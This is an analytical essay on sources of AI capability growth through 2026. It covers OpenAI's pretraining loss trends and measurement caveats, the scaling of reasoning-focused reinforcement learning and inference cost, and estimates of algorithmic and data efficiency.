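The flat stretch in OpenAI's chart could mean that larger runs stopped helping or that the company stopped making its runs larger. Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 points to the second explanation. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that a run continuing the old pattern of growth would have taken at least 200,000 GPUs (the chips that train and run these models), and that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. By one estimate, 44 percent of the company's computing power went to answering users, leaving just over half for all training and experiments.

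In October 2025, Transformer added an economic reason to this physical one: researchers had found cheaper ways to turn compute into performance. It therefore argued that pretraining had paused, and reported that Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's former chief research officer, Bob McGrew, also wrote that "pre-training isn't dead". The losses of 2026 support their main point, since pretraining did start to improve again.

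*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, calls it basically common knowledge that OpenAI "failed to scale up pretraining" for two years, which is different from deciding not to scale up. If large runs broke down for engineering reasons, OpenAI lost two years without learning whether a successful run would have followed the curve. If the runs finished with losses above the prediction, the scaling law had failed. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the predicted and actual loss for each run.

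GPT-4.5 is the only model from these years that comes close to testing the scaling law. A natural guess is that it used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, since a whole version number used to mean a hundredfold increase and this was half of one. The loss fell by 0.034, from about 0.91 to 0.876. With the original Chinchilla constants, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 29 percent. If 0.034 was 29 percent of GPT-4's reducible loss, then that reducible loss was 0.117 and the irreducible loss is about 0.79. But OpenAI has since trained a model that reached 0.76, so the irreducible loss must be below 0.76. If the compute guess is right, the drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was therefore less than 29 percent of GPT-4's reducible loss.

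This is weak evidence of a shortfall. The Chinchilla constants describe models tested on general text, and the exponent for OpenAI's code could easily be smaller. GPT-4.5 may also have learned from a different mixture of text and code than GPT-4 did. And if its compute rose fivefold instead of the guessed tenfold, the expected cut shrinks to about 21 percent, which would fit an irreducible loss of about 0.75 and explain most of the apparent shortfall.

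### Could the shape be an artefact?

Toby Ord, who made the scaling paradox argument, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, thinks this is unlikely but possible. Three features of the measurement could each distort a different part of the curve.

Loss per token is hard to compare between models that use different tokenizers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o uses o200k, which has about 200,000. A larger vocabulary can split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one. At a loss of 0.91 per token, GPT-4's total loss on the file would be 910. At 0.904 per token, GPT-4o's would be 859. GPT-4o's total loss would be 5.6 percent lower, but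 a chart of loss per token would show an improvement of less than 1 percent.

Mowshowitz relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this change. If it did not, the chart probably omits some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But the change cannot explain why the loss stayed flat after GPT-4o, and it happened nearly two years too early to explain the fall in 2026.

The usual remedy is to measure loss per byte of text, since the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

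$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2}\times\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests using bits per byte for comparisons between companies. If an average token has four bytes, a loss of 0.819 nats per token is 1.18 bits per token, or about 0.30 bits per byte.

Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small, which makes the average loss noisy. If the set has 100,000 tokens and the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average is 2/√100,000, or about 0.006. Noise of that size could hide the difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3, but it would be far too small to produce the difference of more than 0.1 between GPT-4.5 and the model at 0.76. The noise also partly cancels when two models are tested on the same text, because a passage that is unusually hard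 for one is usually hard for the other. A harder problem is that a small collection of one company's code may be unrepresentative even of code.

The most serious doubt concerns training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Because the models had learned from different data, Patel and Han chose not to rank them by loss on one fixed dataset and used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. A model trained on text that resembles the test will have a lower loss on it, whether or not the model is better at anything else. OpenAI's chart does compare models by loss on one fixed dataset. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its training data in 2026, the loss on company code would fall for that reason alone.

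OpenAI concedes a version of this point. Pachocki writes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from so little code that their losses on code would be a poor guide to their general abilities. He chose the company's codebase anyway because it gives the numbers OpenAI now relies on most to judge pretraining progress. That is a reasonable choice for an internal tool, and the company presumably knows when it has changed the data, but readers of the chart don't.

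Microsoft has provided a partial check on OpenAI's results. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same code with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, according to a statement by Suleyman that Mowshowitz reproduces. Suleyman places this in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026. A second company has thus reached a loss far below GPT-4.5's on this test. If OpenAI's low losses came only from a peculiarity of its training data, such as leaked fragments of the test code, Microsoft's data would need to have the same peculiarity. But the two companies are close partners and Microsoft had access to the test set, so this check is weaker than one by an unrelated company. Anthropic's curve gives a little more support. It uses different test data and also shows nearly equal losses in 2024 and early 2025 and a large fall late in 2026.

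I expect a corrected chart to show somewhat more progress before GPT-4o, and perhaps a smaller fall in 2026. I doubt that any of these corrections could remove the fall altogether.

### The fall of 2026

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. It says AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Pachocki thinks that, as soon as 2027, AI could bring many basic advances in pretraining in quick succession, as he saw happen in mathematics. The split between investment and automation matters for future progress because a company can use up its backlog of ideas, while automated research could speed up as the models improve.

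gw thinks a backlog explains most of it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model with the code name Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to the break in METR's fit. On gw's account, OpenAI first solved its problems with large pretraining runs, then applied two years of ordinary improvements by human researchers, and then scaled up quickly with computing power that it had not been using for pretraining. Outside estimates put the length of a company's largest runs at three to four months. The commenter infers a gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which leaves enough time for such a run, or for several that overlap.

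The commenter doesn't claim to know this is true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes the METR post for leaving it out. The complaint seems fair, because fitting a line with a break to a dozen or so models can show when the slope changed but not why. Mowshowitz's reading of the chart is also consistent with a recovery. He puts GPT-5.5 at about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so in the first half of 2026 OpenAI was still returning to a level it had reached a year earlier with a model it then moved away from.

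The two explanations predict different future rates of decline. From GPT-4's release to November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.15, or 0.04 a year. If 2026 was mostly catching up, the yearly fall should drop back towards that rate once OpenAI has used its backlog of ideas and idle compute. If AI contributions are becoming the main cause, the fall should stay near 0.156 a year or get steeper, at least until the irreducible loss limits further progress. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's unreleased model continues the decline, but it came too soon after GPT-6.2 Astra to show which explanation is right.

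The backlog theory depends on OpenAI's particular troubles with pretraining, so it doesn't easily explain Anthropic's unreleased November model. Anthropic's loss also fell substantially in late 2026, and Microsoft reached 0.819 in the same year. Three companies are unlikely to have cleared separate backlogs within a few months of each other by chance. The improvements may have had a common cause, such as new data centres coming into use, ideas spreading between companies, or AI help with research.

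## How did reasoning training and inference compute add capability?

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, although their base models predict text almost equally well. Most of that gain probably came from two changes after pretraining. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason through problems, then let it write a much longer chain of reasoning before answering.

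### Training on checkable answers

This kind of RL needs tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical procedure, which they ran mostly at Meta. They start with a model that has already learned from examples of written-out reasoning, and then repeat these steps thousands of times:

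1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 maths problems. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. Each has room for about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 tokens of solution.
2. A program discards the reasoning, checks the final answer, and gives the attempt +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts at the same problem. The result is the attempt's advantage.
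4. The procedure adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average score is −0.5, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 1.875, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

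If attempts that double-check a calculation or start again after a mistake reach the right answer more often, RL makes those habits more common without anyone telling the model how to reason. Such attempts are also longer, so the chains of reasoning tend to lengthen during training. Khatri and colleagues had to limit the length because very long attempts made training unstable. When an attempt ran too long, their software inserted a sentence saying that time was up, and the model had to give its answer.

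None of this affects pretraining loss, which developers measure before RL begins. Loss on ordinary text could even be higher after RL, because RL rewards right answers rather than good predictions of what people write.

### The two curves of o1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the model ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would have placed among the top 500 students in the United States on AIME, a qualifying exam for the country's mathematical olympiad. The company also reported that o1 kept improving with more RL and with more time to think. It plotted the model's AIME accuracy against RL compute in one chart and against inference compute in another. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them.

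Toby Ord compared how steeply accuracy rises with inference compute and with RL compute. Over what he estimated to be about a hundredfold increase in each, accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 percent with more inference compute, but only from about 33 to 66 percent with more RL compute. He found that a hundredfold increase in inference compute often raises other models' accuracy from 20 to 80 percent on other benchmarks too, though some level off earlier. Since the RL curve is about half as steep, he concluded that going from 20 to 80 percent would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

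The exact multiple depends on the shape of the curve. On a straight line, RL adds 16.5 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so a gain of 60 points takes about 4,000 times as much compute. An S-shaped curve better suits a score that stays between 0 and 100 percent, and it gives about 11,000 times as much. Ord also checked his figure against OpenAI's training curve for o3, which rises from about 26 to 88 percent over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute.

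Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recommends taking the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt". The charts have few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of training costs. Better algorithms can also change the slope a lot. Epoch AI points out that the best method in Khatri and colleagues' experiments improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, an older method, though the experiments used far less compute than OpenAI used for o1.

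Inference compute can replace some training compute, but the best results need both. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reports that performance stops improving beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period studied. Models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget. To get the same performance with a tenth of the training compute, a developer needs about 25 times as much inference compute, and even more on long, hard tasks.

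### Where the RL curve levels off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) on finding the shape of the RL curve. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters. Every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and they fitted the share of right answers, *R*, to an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

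$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here *C* is the RL compute, *R*₀ is the starting score and *A* is the ceiling. *C*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. For their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The later results fell close to the prediction. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, with a margin of error of about 0.02.

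A power law fitted to the same data did much worse. It gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that a model could solve every problem with enough RL. Excluding data from the first few thousand GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, but the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645.

The fitted value of *B* for this run was 1.70, which makes the levelling off abrupt. Suppose the starting score is 0.25 and the midpoint is 5,000 GPU-hours (both numbers are invented):

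| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 0.258 | – |
| 5,000 | 0.448 | 19 points |
| 50,000 | 0.637 | 19 points |
| 500,000 | 0.645 | less than 1 point |

Someone who had seen only the first three rows would expect another 19 points. The curve becomes a power law far above the midpoint, where each tenfold increase in compute removes about 98 percent of the remaining distance to the ceiling. In the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase removes only 29 percent of the reducible loss. Pretraining therefore slows down gradually over many orders of magnitude of compute, while a single RL run can go from rapid improvement to almost none within one order of magnitude.

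But this ceiling is specific to one model and one training method. The chips that generated the attempts and the chips that updated the parameters computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the mismatch shrank and the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches of problems and longer chains of reasoning also raised the ceiling, although both slowed early progress. A much larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance using a sixth as much RL compute. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so a ceiling of 0.645 is little evidence of how the model would do on other kinds of work.

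Developers can't easily tell in advance when a training run will level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, for 200 steps. They fitted the results with a sigmoid, which eventually levels off, and a logarithmic curve, which keeps rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. The two fitted about equally well. They then continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. A model trained on maths alone stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while a model trained on maths and code began to level off. Cheng and colleagues also note that Meta reported steady logarithmic gains for its Muse Spark model in 2026. Those gains were in training scores, and they don't rule out a later plateau, because a sigmoid also rises steadily in its middle section.

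### Who pays for longer reasoning?

A company pays for RL training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for inference compute every time someone asks a question. If most of the gain from reasoning models comes from longer answers, each new level of ability adds a permanent running cost.

Ord argues that most of the improvement from reasoning models comes from their longer outputs. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he assumed to be its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, and took the older model's distance below that line as the gain from RL at a fixed length. He attributed the rest of the improvement to writing more, up to about 30 times as many tokens.

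| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (olympiad qualifier) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier estimated that longer reasoning accounted for about half of the gain. They attributed all of the new model's gain with reasoning mode off to RL, but even in that mode it wrote about twice as much as the old model. Ord's correction for length seems right, but the table is better evidence of who pays for the improvement than of what produced it, because the two causes behind his percentages are not independent. The older model had not learned to use 30 times as many tokens productively, so most of the gain in the third column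 would not have happened without RL.

Epoch AI agrees that RL works largely by making longer outputs useful, but doubts that the cost of those outputs will stay high. Its main example is FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 did as well with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell less than the token count, by a factor of about three in eight months, or about five a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten a year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

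The cost falls because chips get cheaper, developers train small models to imitate large ones, and newer models can reason more concisely. Epoch AI warns that this trend may overstate progress because the small imitation models do better on benchmarks than in real use. It also warns that models below some size may never be good at long tasks.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises another objection. AI systems use more compute partly because they do larger tasks, which also cost more when people do them. Suppose a person earns $100 an hour and a model completes a one-hour task for $5. If its successor completes a ten-hour task for $50, that is still 5 percent of what the person would charge. Developers could repeat that kind of progress many times. If the successor instead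 completes a two-hour task for $80, the share rises to 40 percent, and after one more step like that, hiring the person would be cheaper. Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for this second pattern.

He suspects that most progress during 2025 followed the first pattern, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they are not evidence that he is right. A reader of the post proposed testing whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If it does, AI is getting more expensive relative to people.

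Because prices are falling, today's abilities are unlikely to stay expensive. The trend is weaker evidence about the newest systems, which always run at launch prices. For those, Greenblatt's ratio is the right measure. It can't be determined from Ord's table, which keeps the tasks fixed and omits what a person would charge.

### New abilities or old ones?

Researchers also disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using the ones it has. They usually test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem. Pass@*k* is the share of problems that it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

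$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If RL raises pass@1 but the original model catches up at pass@64, RL has made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve.

Many results suggest that RL makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve in some attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 school-level maths problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt) by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 (the share solved at least once in 64 attempts) from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper concludes that RL "does not expand" what a model can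 do.

Pass@64 can drop because RL can make a model stop using rare approaches. Suppose a model solves one problem 40 percent of the time and another 5 percent. Its pass@1 is 22.5 percent and its pass@64 is about 98 percent. If RL raises the first probability to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 doubles to 45 percent but pass@64 falls to 50 percent.

Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of RL depends on the task. On most maths tests, RL raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. Across 16 attempts per question, RL reduced the average number of different strategies from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 percent of the attempts after RL used a strategy that the original model had not used in its 16 attempts at that question. This isn't strong evidence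 that RL taught the model new strategies, since a strategy that the original model uses 2 percent of the time will be missing from 16 attempts 72 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues also showed mathematically that RL can widen or narrow the range of solved problems just by changing how often the model picks strategies it already has.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, make the bolder claim that RL can teach models that use tools something new. Their model answered questions by searching a collection of documents, and in the hardest category it had to use the result of one search to write the next. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77 and the RL-trained model solved 81. The RL-trained model solved five that the original did not, and missed one that the original solved. A split at least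 that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. On maths problems, which were not part of the RL training, each model solved three that the other did not. The result is suggestive but far too small to establish the claim.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) could look more closely because they used chess puzzles with known best moves. They trained small language models on human games, then on written-out reasoning, and finally with RL on puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move into the model's top three from a probability below 5 percent, but it also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why pass@16 barely improved in the larger models.

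Both camps could claim this result, because the move's probability was low, at 4 percent, but not zero. A clearer case is hard to find because of how RL training works. When every attempt at a problem fails, the model gets no signal, so RL alone has to start from a success that the model can reach by chance. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) got around this by having a teacher help with a small number of problems at the edge of the model's ability. Once some attempts succeeded, RL could reinforce them, and pass@256 improved more consistently than with ordinary RL. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar current consensus, that RL sharpens a model's choices on problems it can already solve and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

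The distinction also matters less for long tasks, where gains in accuracy at each step compound. The original model may be able to do every step, yet almost never finish the task until RL makes it more reliable. RL can therefore produce large gains in overall progress even if the sceptics are right about its effect on each step.

### A one-time gain?

RL was cheap at first because it started from almost nothing. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, at 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. They also report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3. If pretraining costs 1 unit, repeated tenfold increases in RL have the following effect on the total:

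| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | ×1.09 |
| 1 | 2 | ×1.8 |
| 10 | 11 | ×5.5 |
| 100 | 101 | ×9.2 |

While RL uses much less compute than pretraining, a company can increase RL compute tenfold for little money. Once RL catches up, each further increase raises the total cost of training nearly in proportion. In October 2025, Ord estimated that developers had already scaled up RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. He thought they were close to using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and that xAI had reached that point with Grok 4. If he is right, the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 was partly a one-time gain.

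If RL compute can grow only as fast as total compute, and total compute quadruples every year, the next tenfold increase will take about 20 months, compared with the roughly four months between OpenAI's releases of o1 and o3. But RL can keep adding capability after its compute growth slows if other aspects of it improve. Better algorithms have already raised the performance RL can reach, and Epoch AI notes that much of the work since o3 has gone into applying RL to new subjects, where the first gains may again take little compute.

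Better base models also let RL make further gains. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that a model's pretraining loss closely predicted its score after RL, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.99. Models trained on more games also improved faster during RL. As total compute grew, the best share to use for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent for their 20-million-parameter model, so RL worked best when it grew along with pretraining. They found the same link between pretraining and RL in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and nobody outside the companies can check whether the pattern holds for theirs.

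If it does, a long halt in pretraining would eventually slow RL too, as Pachocki's view implies. Reasoning models kept improving while pretraining losses were flat from 2023 to 2025 because RL could still be scaled up a lot inexpensively. By the time the room for inexpensive scaling was running out, OpenAI's pretraining loss had started to fall again, which should have given RL a better model to start from.

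## How much came from better methods, data and tools?

Developers can also get a better model from the same compute by finding a design that learns faster, tuning the training procedure or choosing better text. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much less compute is needed to reach the same result. If reaching a certain loss took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year and takes 3 × 10²⁴ this year, efficiency has tripled.

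Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If a company's training compute grows fourfold every year and its efficiency threefold, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If the company then stops increasing its training compute, its effective compute still grows threefold a year. With a scaling exponent of 0.15, roughly that of the Chinchilla law, the reducible loss would fall by 31 percent a year before the change and by 15 percent a year after it, so progress would continue at about half the pace.

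This example assumes that threefold is the right number, and that efficiency would keep growing at the same rate without more compute. Researchers disagree about both assumptions.

### From three to sixty times a year

The figure of three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), for which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed 230 language models. They estimated that efficiency doubled about every eight months, a 2.8-fold increase each year, and grew about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

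Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a higher figure: each year, developers need about six times less compute to reach the same capability. This estimate starts from test scores instead of loss. The best models gained about 0.6 units a year on the original scale of Epoch AI's capability index, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Epoch AI then used data on training compute to work out how much of that gain came from compute and how much from software. A simple version of such an analysis is

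$$\text{capability} = a\,\log_{10}(\text{compute}) + b\,(\text{year}) + \text{constant}$$

where *a* is the gain from ten times the compute and *b* is the yearly gain from everything else. The yearly efficiency gain is then 10^(*b*/*a*).

The answer is very sensitive to *a*. Suppose compute grew fourfold a year. Efficiency then grew about sixfold a year if ten times the compute adds 0.43 units, threefold if it adds 0.55, and thirteenfold if it adds 0.35. It is hard to estimate *a* because developers increased their compute and improved their methods in the same years, so any estimate of this kind has a wide margin of error.

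The two figures also measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text, while Epoch AI's index scores finished models, so the benefits of reasoning training count as better software. Ho and Berg valued the step from ordinary to reasoning models at about ten times the pretraining compute. Spread over three years, that is a factor of 2.2 a year, enough to turn 2.8 into about six. (The close match is partly luck, since three years is an arbitrary choice.)

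A researcher at MIRI got far higher numbers, estimating that the compute needed to catch up with an earlier frontier falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Unlike the leader, a company that is catching up knows the goal is reachable and roughly how others reached it, and it can train on the leading model's answers. The MIRI estimate is useful for judging how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls, but it would greatly overstate how fast the frontier would move if everybody stopped adding compute.

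### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and changed one component at a time to see how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together gave a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even with generous allowances for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, such as better data, the total gain was about 76-fold.

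Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer's loss fell along a steeper power law. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to 2023 compute budgets gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. The Chinchilla advice on balancing parameters and text, which also matters more in larger runs, added a factor of 3.7. All the changes together gave a 3,360-fold gain, and these two accounted for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

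The growing advantage follows from the difference in exponents. If the old method's reducible loss is *k*₁*C*⁻ᵃ and the new method's is *k*₂*C*⁻ᵇ, then to match the new method at compute *C*, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

$$\text{gain}(C) = \left(\frac{k_1}{k_2}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,b/a-1}$$

With hypothetical exponents of 0.08 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one, the efficiency gain grows with compute *C* as *C*⁰·²⁵, so every quadrupling of compute multiplies it by 1.41. A company that quadrupled its compute every year would record a 41 percent efficiency gain each year from that one change of method, even if its researchers had no new ideas.

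The choice of baseline can therefore determine the result. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of growing mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at twice the baseline when measured against ordinary transformers.

If this is right, compute and methods are not fully separate sources of progress. Suppose that a factor of 1.41 in the opening example's threefold yearly gain comes from running old inventions at larger scale. Freezing compute would then reduce the yearly gain from 3 times to about 2.1 times. It could also keep new inventions from being noticed, because a method that looks useless in a small run may help only in a large one.

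However, the 352-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change it a lot. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues had estimated that the transformer was equivalent to only about seven times the compute, which on a logarithmic scale is a fifth of all the gains they measured.

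Davidson (2026) replies in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect exists, but he thinks it hardly distorts the numbers AI companies use themselves. He guesses that they compare each new model with the previous year's methods, not with a design from 2012. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company records a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, it should use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the corrected gain is 2.5 times.

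Davidson is probably right that the bias is modest over one year, since compute has little time to grow between the two measurements. But he invented the size of the correction in his example, and he asks companies to publish the real one. Gundlach and colleagues' criticism applies more strongly to Ho and colleagues' estimate, which covers a decade in which training compute grew by many orders of magnitude.

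### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic has disclosed a figure that suggests better methods played a large role. According to 机器之心, McCandlish announced in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that many had used far less. Kaplan explained that algorithmic progress had been fast enough to account for most of the growth in capability. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

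Outsiders had expected larger training runs. One forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably came from a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. McCandlish's statement contradicts neither, because Mythos 5 may be one of the exceptions and other companies may have trained larger models.

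Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was also below the line. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger (quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, 2025). The model scored 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index, and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 less than two years later. If much of this rise happened below 10²⁶ FLOP, training compute alone is a poor guide to what a model can do.

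But compute can grow a lot while staying under a ceiling. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 10²⁵ FLOP and a later model used 8 × 10²⁵, compute grew eightfold and both models are still under the limit. The count also covers only a single training run, so it leaves out the compute used for the experiments that led to the method and for any larger model that wrote training data for a smaller one. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research for this reason. A company that stopped buying chips would also make less algorithmic progress, even if none of its final training runs needed the extra chips.

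The disclosure could also change the efficiency estimates. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold. If compute actually only doubled each year, efficiency must have grown twelvefold for the same total growth. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60 or 80 percent of overall progress. On a logarithmic scale, with compute growing fourfold a year, a 60 percent share would require efficiency to grow eightfold a year, and an 80 percent share would require an implausible 256-fold. With compute only doubling, the required growth would be 2.8-fold and 16-fold.

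The statement also has legal consequences. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers.

### Better data

A developer can improve its training text by selecting it more carefully, for example by training a small program to recognise useful pages and discarding the rest. To measure the benefit, researchers train the same model on different collections with the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues describe a large comparison by Li and others, who claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for their filtered collection, DCLM. Most of the older web collections in that study were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

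Patel and Han concluded from their own experiments that data accounts for most pretraining progress, which seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues' emphasis on the transformer. Much of the difference comes from the periods they cover. Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, two years after the biggest change in design, the introduction of the transformer.

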